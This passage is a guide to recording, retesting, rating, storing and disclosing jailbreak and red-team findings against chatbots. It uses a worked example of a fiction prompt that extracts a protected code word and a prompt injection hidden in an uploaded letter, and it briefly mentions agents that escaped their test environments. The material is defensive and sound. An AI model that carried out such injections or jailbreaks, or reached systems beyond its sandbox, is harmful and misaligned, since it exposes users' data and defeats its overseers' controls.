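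ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, so it is poorly suited to recording tests that involve innocent users. When Bullwinkel and colleagues recorded their tests of how a chatbot treats people in distress, they entered "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, although someone who has just lost a relative isn't trying to evade anything. They encourage other teams to use only the parts of the scheme that suit them. For tests like these, a team could leave the tactics blank.

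### What someone needs to repeat the test

In the picture example, the model "often" complied. The published record omits the model's name and version, the date and the number of attempts. Microsoft's internal records may well contain these details, but a team that copied only the published headings couldn't tell a year later whether its model had improved. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that one harmful answer doesn't show how likely the same prompt is to work again.

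Eight more fields would fill most of the gap: model version, date, system instructions, settings, tools enabled, number of attempts, scorer and reviewer confidence.

The model version and test date matter because developers keep changing models after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than those tested at launch. If a supplier doesn't give a precise version, the date at least narrows down which one was tested.

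System instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded harmfully to about 5.3% of harmful requests without the system instructions used on the claude.ai website, and to 0.5% with them. A tester who recorded only the model's name could misjudge the failure rate by a factor of 11.

Settings include the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A mistake in the set-up can go unnoticed for some time. OpenAI misconfigured a health test of Astra and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them.

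The record should list the tools the model could use, since a chatbot that can issue refunds can do more damage than one that can only talk. It should also list the attacker's tools. Outside testers of Fable 5.1 obtained a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) in four sessions, but each time they needed a second, less capable model to supply critical parts. Without that detail, a reader would attribute the whole exploit to Fable 5.1.

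Different scorers can give very different success rates for the same attack, so the record should name the person who scored the answers, or the program and its version. When Anthropic changed one of its automated tests and upgraded a grader, it reran the test on three older models to make the results comparable. Reviewers can record their confidence as a single word with a reason, so that later readers know which cases reviewers might disagree on.

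A record is also more useful if it names the rule the model broke and explains why the tester tried the attack. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues observe that red teamers rarely document the choices behind their prompts, so others can't easily see what the tests left out.

### A complete example

Suppose a bicycle shop has a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The shop's test lead puts a made-up code word in the chatbot's instructions and tells it never to reveal the word. The word stands in for a real secret, such as a staff discount code, but doesn't unlock anything. A tester finds a message that seems to work, sends it in 20 new conversations, and gets the word in three of them.

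| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The chatbot sometimes reveals a protected word when a customer asks for a story |
| Date and tester | 5 October 2026; one employee, two hours |
| System | Customer chatbot on the shop's private test site, with its usual filter on answers |
| Model version | The supplier's version dated 1 September 2026 |
| System instructions | Version 12, stored separately with the code word blanked out |
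| Settings | Temperature 0.7; answers of up to 300 words |
| Tools enabled | Product search only |
| Rule broken | "Never reveal the code word" |
| Actor | A customer who wants a discount and is willing to trick the chatbot |
| Tactics | AI Model Access, then Defense Evasion (ATLAS release 2026.07) |
| Techniques | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), by means of fiction; LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) |
| Procedure | Start a new conversation, send the message in attachment A once, and save the answer. Repeat 20 times |
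| Attacker's tools | A script that sends the message; no other AI model |
| Weakness | The model can read the secret, and the filter doesn't check answers for it |
| Impact | None in this test. With a real code, customers could get discounts they aren't entitled to |
| Result | 3 reveals in 20 attempts: 15%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 36% |
| Other attempts | 46 messages using nine other approaches, all unsuccessful. The message in attachment A also worked once before the 20 counted attempts |
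| Scorer | A script searched for the exact word, and a second employee read all 20 answers for disguised versions |
| Reviewer confidence | High, because the exact word appeared in all three answers |
| Severity | Low. It would be medium if the word were a real discount code |
| Repair and owner | The web developer will keep real codes out of the instructions and make the filter block the test word, which stays in place for the retest |
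| Condition for closing | The four checks in the retest plan |
| Attachment A (restricted) | The exact message, all 20 answers and the code word |

An engineer can see from the main record that the attack used fiction, but the record contains nothing a customer could paste into the chatbot. The exact message is in the attachment, and the team decides separately who may read it.

The technique labels required some judgement. MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* covers prompts that make a model leak private or proprietary information, which fits a secret code. A closely related technique, *Extract LLM System Prompt*, covers obtaining the model's standing instructions. The tester got one word from those instructions, so another reviewer might reasonably have chosen that label. Either label would do, as long as the team always labels such cases the same way.

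The interval shows how little 20 attempts can establish. The usual textbook formula adds and subtracts a margin from 15%, which here gives a range of about −1% to 31%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

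For 3 successes in 20, this gives 5.2% to 36.0%. A customer who tried five times would have a 23% chance of getting the word at the low end of that range and an 89% chance at the high end.

The same uncertainty affects the retest. It would be natural to send the message 20 more times and close the finding if nothing leaked. But if the true rate is 5%, a chatbot that nobody had repaired would pass that test 36% of the time. The shop's retest plan therefore has four checks:

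- The original message doesn't reveal the word in any of 300 new conversations. If the true rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time.
- Five variations, written by someone who didn't make the repair, don't reveal it in 60 conversations each. At least one asks for the word in disguise, for example spelled backwards, because a filter that looks for the exact word would miss that.
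- The chatbot still answers 50 ordinary questions about discounts properly.
- On the same day, the original message still works at least once in 60 attempts on the old version. If it doesn't, something other than the repair may have changed.

The shop can run hundreds of attempts because a script does nearly all the scoring. If a pharmacist had to read every answer, 60 attempts without a failure might be a more realistic condition, though that would only rule out failure rates of about 5% or more.

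OpenAI does this kind of retesting on a large scale, rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against new models. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why failed attempts belong in the record

If the shop's tester had saved only the three successful conversations, a reader might think the message always worked. The reader also needs the 17 failures to calculate the success rate.

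The 46 failures with other approaches matter because trying many messages and reporting only the best one can make it look more effective than it is. Suppose a tester tries ten different messages 20 times each, and each message really works 5% of the time. There is a 54% chance that at least one of them will succeed three or more times. If that happens and the tester reports only the best message, its reported success rate will be at least 15%, three times the true rate. To avoid this, the shop's tester first found a promising message, then ran it 20 more times and counted only those attempts.

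Leaving out failed attacks also distorts comparisons between models. A collection of only the attacks that beat the old model will make almost any new model look better. OpenAI said it expected older models to do worse on one of its own jailbreak tests because the prompts had been designed to beat them. The collection would also miss attacks that failed on the old model but would work on the new one, so a team should keep some of its failures and retry them after every major update.

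A failed attempt needs only one line in a log, with the date, the version, the type of attack, the number of tries and how it ended. The ending matters because attempts fail for different reasons. The model may have refused or given a useless answer, or a filter may have blocked the request. If the connection dropped, the attempt isn't evidence about safety and shouldn't count. The tester should also note if they gave up early, since a message that works a quarter of the time can still fail ten times in a row.

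### Severity ratings

A team with hundreds of findings has to decide which to fix first, so it needs some way to rank them. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating jailbreaks and invited criticism, noting that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has been developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, partly so that companies can describe risks to governments in consistent terms. It has four parts:

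- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they could already do
- *Breadth*: how many different harmful tasks it works on
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could find it

The bicycle shop's finding would score high on the last two of the four scores, because the attack takes one message and MITRE lists fiction among the common strategies. It would score low on the first two, because the word unlocks nothing and the tester tried to extract only one secret. The scores are more useful separately, since an average would rate the finding medium, which is too high for a useless word.

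Critics say severity scales give false precision, and this objection is strongest when a team does arithmetic with the scores. Suppose the pharmacy chain rates harm from 1 to 4 and multiplies it by how often the failure occurs. Its chatbot recommends ibuprofen to a customer on warfarin in 3 of 20 attempts, which scores 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. It is rude to customers in 12 of 20 attempts, which scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The two failures tie, although the first could put somebody in hospital. Nobody has shown that a 4 is four times as bad as a 1, and uncertainty in the ibuprofen rate alone could put that failure's score anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4.

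A team that didn't rate its findings would end up fixing them in an arbitrary order. It is better to use a few levels, each defined by what the team will do. "Critical" could mean stopping the release, "high" fixing the problem before release, "medium" fixing it in the next version, and "low" recording it and checking again later. Reviewers who disagree about a rating would then be arguing about what to do rather than about a number. The record should give a reason for the level and report the failure rate separately.

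Anthropic designed its framework for cyber attacks. Like Scale's, it doesn't suit failures such as the ibuprofen advice, where the user is the victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident.

People may also disagree about whether there was a jailbreak to rate. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reported that Anthropic denied a researcher had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. The company said he had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, and that separate filters protect against the most dangerous uses. Both sides could be right, because a model can break one of its own rules while the filters around it still work. Recording which rule the model broke and which safeguards were switched on would reduce such disagreements.

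### What developers publish

For a long time, outsiders could learn very little from published accounts of red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Only three had published examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and only one had released all 38,961 of its attacks. None gave the full cost. Every exercise found problems, but it was often hard to tell whether the developer had dealt with them.

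Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for red teams to answer. Before testing, a team would state which version it was attacking, what safeguards were in place and how much risk was acceptable. Afterwards, it would report the time, money and expertise it had used, who was in charge of repairs, and why it was withholding any details. The researchers also wanted reports to name important risks that nobody had tested. This seems easy and useful, since readers may otherwise assume that an unmentioned risk was tested and found to be small.

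Two system cards from September 2026 contain considerably more detail. In the section on cyber safeguards, Anthropic names the three outside organisations that tested Fable 5.1 and says they attacked the version with safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts, but Anthropic doesn't say how many hours it spent. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information for two.

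The most informative part of the card covers results that the testers and the developer judged differently. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one consisted of finding and repairing a flaw, which its rules allow, and that in the other ten the testers had split the job into requests that its rules also allow. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. Readers can judge whether Anthropic was too generous to itself only because the card includes both the original count and the company's reasons for disagreeing.

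The section doesn't include how many people did the testing, what they knew or what the testing cost. Hours are also more useful when a developer gives them for each group of testers. In a statement about an earlier model, Fable 5, Anthropic reported "thousands of hours in total" across government bodies, private organisations and its own staff, but the total doesn't show how much of the testing was independent. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that outside testers were getting only days with new models. A breakdown by group would help readers judge whether that was enough.

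OpenAI's card is more precise about numbers. Its jailbreak section covers attacks by AI models, including GPT-Red, and states that OpenAI switched off its production safeguards, so the results describe only the model itself. It gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of attack prompts, half of which came from an attacker not used in Astra's training. This is a fairer test than reusing familiar attacks. For longer conversations, it reports how the model's success rate changes with the number of attempts, counting a success only if the model resists every attempt. The card also has a dated list of corrections, which any team could add to its own records.

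Both companies describe their jailbreak tests in general terms and leave out the prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Withholding these details may be right for attacks that could still work, but Feffer and colleagues' list would require the companies to explain why they did so.

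## How to store, share and publish jailbreak records

A record that lets an engineer repeat a jailbreak also lets an attacker repeat it. NIST warned in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) that details of a system's weaknesses would give an adversary "a blueprint and roadmap" for breaking in. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) supports applying such advice to AI, arguing that AI red teaming is a specialised form of computer-security red teaming and should adopt that field's best practices. But NIST's guide predates chatbot jailbreaks, so a team still has to work out for itself who might misuse its records.

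### Who might misuse the archive

A threat model lists who could cause harm and how. For an archive of jailbreaks, it might look like this:

| Who | What they could do | Measures that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Steal working prompts and use them before the developer repairs the model | Isolated storage, encryption, early deletion |
| Insider | Sell a prompt, or leak one to embarrass the employer | Access by role, access logs |
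| Careless colleague | Email a transcript to the wrong person, or paste it into a public chatbot | Summaries and training copies without hazardous detail |
| AI system that reads the files | Learn the attacks in training, or obey a stored prompt injection | Marker strings, keeping AI tools out of the archive |

A prompt injection stored in an archive still works, so an office assistant that searches the company's files might read and follow it. Chen and colleagues found that models often follow injections they can recognise as attacks, so it is safer to give AI assistants no access to the archive.

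The protection an archive needs depends on its contents. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers $50,000 for a single universal jailbreak of the company's biology safeguards, which suggests that an archive with several unfixed ones is worth stealing. The bicycle shop's archive contains a code word that gives no access to anything. Its main risk is a careless colleague, so a folder that only two people can open is probably enough.

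A working jailbreak prompt becomes much less dangerous once developers have fixed every model it affects, but a harmful output may remain dangerous indefinitely. Correct instructions for making a poison, for example, still work after the model that wrote them is no longer in use.

### Who gets to see what

The bicycle shop kept the exact message and the chatbot's answers in one restricted attachment. A team with more dangerous findings should store prompts and outputs separately, because few people need both. An engineer retraining a model to refuse an attack needs the prompt but often not the full answer. A chemist judging the answer doesn't need to know how the red teamer got it, and most managers need only the summary.

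Even a summary can reveal too much. Anyone who reads that the shop's chatbot reveals its secret when a customer asks for a story could probably find a working message in an afternoon, since the shop's tester needed only two hours. This hardly matters when the method is so obvious, but the UK AI Security Institute had to devise a new method to jailbreak one of the systems it tested. When the method is new, it is the valuable part, and a widely shared summary should name only the broad family of attack.

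NIST recommends isolating the stored results from the everyday network, limiting access to people whose roles require it, and encrypting the data. Encryption protects the files on a stolen laptop, but it doesn't help if an attacker takes over the account of someone who has already unlocked them. NIST also recommends a separate login for the encrypted files, which makes such an attack harder.

Access logs record who opened each file and when, so they can show that an engineer with two findings to repair has opened forty attachments. Somebody has to read the logs to notice this, preferably somebody outside the red team. Logs seldom prevent a leak, and they can't detect someone photographing a screen.

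Strict limits on access can also make prompts less secure. If an engineer has to wait a week for permission to see a prompt, a helpful colleague will probably send it by chat, where the archive's protections don't apply. A team could avoid this by answering requests within a day and ending the engineer's access automatically when the finding closes.

### When to delete a record

NIST sets no standard retention period and advises organisations without a rule of their own to set a period in the test plan. It also says that teams can use old results to see which weaknesses keep coming back and whether repairs are getting faster. The summaries are enough for this purpose, so teams don't need to keep the hazardous detail for it.

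The detail has other uses. A team can rerun old prompts to check whether a model update has undone a repair, and use old outputs to check whether its graders have become more lenient. Majumdar and colleagues describe the same conflict when a company retires an AI system, since its logs remain a privacy risk but also contain lessons for its replacement.

One reasonable policy would be to keep summaries for several years and review each prompt every six months. The team should delete the most dangerous outputs as soon as subject experts have rated them and written down their reasons. The team could no longer check those ratings against the outputs, but that loss is worth accepting for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

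Moving a file to the computer's bin doesn't destroy it. NIST describes overwriting the data, which defeats ordinary recovery software, and stronger methods such as demagnetising or shredding the disk. Outside testers may also have copies. Some organisations don't allow testers to access the data after their final report, and NIST advises these organisations to have a qualified person of their own confirm that the testers have erased it.

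Staff can't delete copies they don't know about, such as those in backups. The model's supplier may also have its own logs of every test conversation, so the test lead should ask before testing starts how long the supplier keeps those logs.

### Training copies and marker strings

Trainees who practise on old findings need realistic transcripts without the hazardous detail. Blacking out the dangerous passages is quick, but it can remove the clues a trainee has to learn to notice. In the story about the locksmith's apprentice, the increasingly exact questions about one lock gave the user away. Rebuilding the attack around a harmless secret, such as the bicycle shop's code word, would be better. Even then, trainees should keep the rebuilt transcripts to themselves, because an attack that one developer has fixed may still work on another developer's model.

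A marker string, also called a canary string, is a unique run of characters that asks AI developers to leave a file out of their training data. It can also reveal a leak, because a model that reproduces the string has probably seen the file or a copy. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, looks for its 28-character marker in two stages. The first is a search for the exact string, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. The second is a search for near matches, which it scores as:

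similarity = 1 − (number of single-character changes needed / length of the longer string)

A model that got two characters wrong would score 1 − 2/28, or 0.93.

*AgentFairBench* uses the same marker in its public files and its unpublished questions, so a match suggests a leak of the unpublished questions only if the model's developer never had access to the public files. That is hard to establish when anyone can download them. A red team should use a marker that appears only in its archive. If each copy also has a different marker, the team can trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

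Markers work only if developers respect them, and the record so far is discouraging. According to the essay *Reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reproduce markers from benchmarks. The markers also appear in blog posts, so this doesn't prove that the developers trained the models on the benchmarks themselves. But Google has chosen not to filter out files with markers and uses other methods to keep benchmark questions out of its training data. Those methods would probably miss a leaked red-team archive, because it isn't a benchmark. Adding a marker takes almost no effort, so a team may as well do it, but it won't stop an attacker, who can delete the marker.

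### Weapons, illegal images and personal data

For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the output is usually more dangerous than the prompt. If an expert has written a marking scheme in advance, the team can record which items the answer got right and leave out the answer itself. A team that must keep the full text should store it on a machine with no network connection and require two people to be present when anyone opens it. The team should also consider what its findings reveal in combination, because ten answers that each omit nine steps of a process may together contain the whole process.

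Some information about nuclear weapons is secret by law. A company's red teamers may not be allowed to read it, and they can't necessarily tell which parts of an answer are secret. Before testing starts, developers should arrange for government specialists to assess answers about nuclear weapons.

Child sexual abuse images don't belong in any archive, even an encrypted one, because possessing them is illegal. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that few gave any guidance on such material. They built a reporting tool in which users state at the start whether a flaw involves it. If it does, the tool rejects the report and directs the user to the appropriate authorities.

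Personal data is a much more common problem, especially for teams that monitor real users. Only about 18 of the pharmacy's 418 monthly alarms would be real attacks, so an archive of every alarm would mostly contain innocent customers' questions about their health. The chain should delete conversations soon after a reviewer clears them, apart from a small sample kept to check the reviewers' work.

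A record with the names removed can still identify someone if it mentions a rare illness and a small town. Majumdar and colleagues note that methods of re-identifying people in supposedly anonymous data keep improving. For training, the chain could write new conversations with the same structure about invented customers. NIST recommends that an organisation's lawyers deal with privacy before testing begins, since a test can capture other people's data.

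### Isolated tests and complete logs

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached systems outside their test environments. A red team's permission to test doesn't cover those systems, and their owners have good reason to treat the intrusion as a real attack.

NIST advises teams to list which systems testers may and may not touch. An agent may ignore this list, so the network has to block access to every system that isn't allowed. The agent should work on copies of the services it needs, with invented customer records and passwords that don't work anywhere else. Before the agent starts, someone who didn't build the test environment should try to break out of it.

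Isolation makes tests less realistic. Microsoft's team found a flaw in an outdated component of a video product, and a simplified copy might have left that component out. A team may therefore need to finish with a short test of the real system, in which a person approves each of the agent's actions.

NIST says a manual log should include at least the date and time, the tester's name, the machine used, the target, the tool, the command and any comments. The log helps an organisation distinguish its testers from a real intruder attacking at the same time, and helps testers answer accusations that they damaged something. For an agent, the log should include every file it opened and every connection it attempted, including those the network blocked, because a blocked connection may be the only early warning that the agent is trying to escape its test environment.

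The log should go straight to a machine that the agent can't reach, or the agent might alter it. Since a complete log contains every prompt and output, it needs the same protection as the rest of the archive. If there is an incident, NIST recommends stopping work on the affected systems until the organisation has dealt with it.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

Many of the flaws a red team finds are in someone else's models. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the developer first and publishes only after it is fixed or an agreed time has passed.

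Suppose the pharmacy chain's penetration tester hides an instruction in a letter that a customer might upload, and in 9 of 20 attempts the chatbot then reveals the customer's list of medicines to a stranger. The test lead first switches off uploads, because that protects customers immediately.

She then writes to the model's developer. Her first message describes the problem and its consequences but leaves out the text of the jailbreak, which she sends once the developer provides an encrypted channel. She includes the success rate as well as an example, because one bad answer could be a fluke but nine in 20 could not. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that rules for disclosing software flaws need adapting to AI partly because a flaw in a model must meet a standard of statistical validity.

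Other developers' models may well have the same weakness, because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. If the lead told only one company, customers of the others would remain exposed, and attackers could learn what to try elsewhere when that company announced a repair. She can't rely on the first company to pass on the warning, because Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors.

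The tester has no permission to attack the other models, so he can't check which are affected. The lead contacts the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps people who find security flaws coordinate with the companies affected. Everyone agrees to publish nothing for the same 60 days, because a company that published early would expose the other companies' customers.

On day 40, the developer provides a repaired version. The original letter no longer works, but one of the tester's five variations works, and the developer needs another two weeks. On day 60, the chain publishes a summary with the affected versions, the type of attack and the success rates before and after the repair. It withholds the text of the letter because one of the other developers hasn't replied.

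Real reports often go less smoothly. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, but jailbreaking only 27%, so the lead would have found a jailbreak harder to report. Even a company with a channel may not fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues cite researchers who warned several companies about an attack using invisible characters, received little response, and found that most had not fixed it.

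Reporting a flaw to several companies also takes time. The 12 reporting systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey had between 7 and 53 fields. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more. They say many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead. Only three of the surveyed systems allowed anonymous reports, and only two, Google's and CERT's, asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to fix first.

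Their tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to reduce this to one form with six required fields. It suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and produces a report that other organisations' software can read. Majumdar and colleagues describe a related 2025 proposal, also led by Longpre, in which a central body would label each report and organisations would subscribe to the labels they needed. Meta, for example, could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model.

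Either arrangement should save effort, but a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for thieves. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally. When it launched in July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, so for now reporters would still have to send most copies themselves. Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to faster fixes.

### Confidentiality clauses in bounties

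Developers that pay for jailbreaks can require participants to keep them confidential. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got a model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering the company's moderation. Both programmes had a nondisclosure agreement that covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward, and it still requires participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

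Secrecy is reasonable here because the prize goes to a prompt that gets dangerous answers from a widely used model. But the 2025 and April 2026 secrecy clauses were broad. A participant who found that the winning prompt also worked on another company's model would apparently have needed OpenAI's permission to warn that company. Participants also could not say publicly that they had reported a flaw and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

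A narrower clause could protect the prompt and the answers just as well. It could let participants warn other affected developers through a coordinator and state publicly when they reported a flaw and whether it can still be exploited. It could also end the ban on discussing the general method once the affected companies have fixed their models.

OpenAI also chooses who takes part in its biology programme from applicants who give their name, affiliation and experience. Anyone can enter the company's bounty for getting ChatGPT to reveal sensitive user data, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. The difference makes sense because leaked data mostly harms the people it concerns, while instructions for a biological weapon could harm far more people. However, asking for an affiliation could put off people like the Melbourne lawyer who did well in Gray Swan's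 contest.

### How much to publish

There are real cases to support both openness and secrecy about jailbreaks. Supporters of openness argue that without published records, outsiders can't check a developer's claims, defend their own products or learn from the developer's failures. Supporters of secrecy argue that publishing a jailbreak gives a tool to people who couldn't have made one.

FAR.AI's success with published material shows that published methods help attackers. But FAR.AI also used that material to show which developers had failed to defend against known attacks, which could help customers choose a safer model. Keeping a method secret also protects less when other people can discover it themselves. For example, GPT-Red's trick of planting false notes was similar to one that a separate group of researchers had found for a contest.

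Experience with ordinary software favours disclosure. Longpre and colleagues cite research which found that disclosure led companies to release repairs much sooner. Piao and colleagues mention critics who accuse AI companies of "security through obscurity", or relying on attackers not to know about a weakness. But a software repair often removes a weakness completely, while retraining a model may only make an attack less likely to work. A prompt that works 5% of the time might still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, so publishing its exact wording can be risky even after a repair.

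Developers can meet many of the demands for openness without publishing the exact wording of jailbreaks. CSET sees value in information that lets outsiders judge how well a company conducted its tests, and in information that helps the field agree on methods for common cases. A developer can provide much of both by answering the questions that Feffer and colleagues proposed for red teams. CSET accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details, including commercial secrets and security.

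In some disputes, however, somebody needs to see the prompt. When Anthropic denied that a researcher had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, readers could not check who was right. Longpre and colleagues describe a better arrangement at DEF CON's 2024 exercise, where an independent panel settled disputes over reported flaws. Such a panel could examine a prompt without making it public.

This is a form of tiered access, in which vetted readers receive more than the public does. The pharmacy's finding might have four tiers:

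| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Public | Affected versions, type of attack, success rates, and the date of the repair |
| Other companies that use the model | The same, plus warning signs and temporary defences, before the public announcement |
| Independent panel or vetted researchers | The working text and test conversations, with customer data removed |
| Affected developers | The working text and all the technical detail they need for a repair |

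If a developer alone chooses the vetted readers for tiered access, it can leave out its critics, so an independent body should at least hear appeals. Each additional reader also makes a leak more likely. If each reader independently had a 1% chance of leaking the text in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five readers and almost 40% with fifty. The group should therefore stay small until the flaw is repaired and grow afterwards.

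For most findings, developers should publish that the flaw exists, its success rate and the state of the repair, but withhold the jailbreak's exact wording until every affected developer has had time to act. They can publish the wording of a harmless example, such as the bicycle shop's request for a story, as soon as the shop has fixed its chatbot. They should not publish a correct recipe for a weapon, even after the repair.
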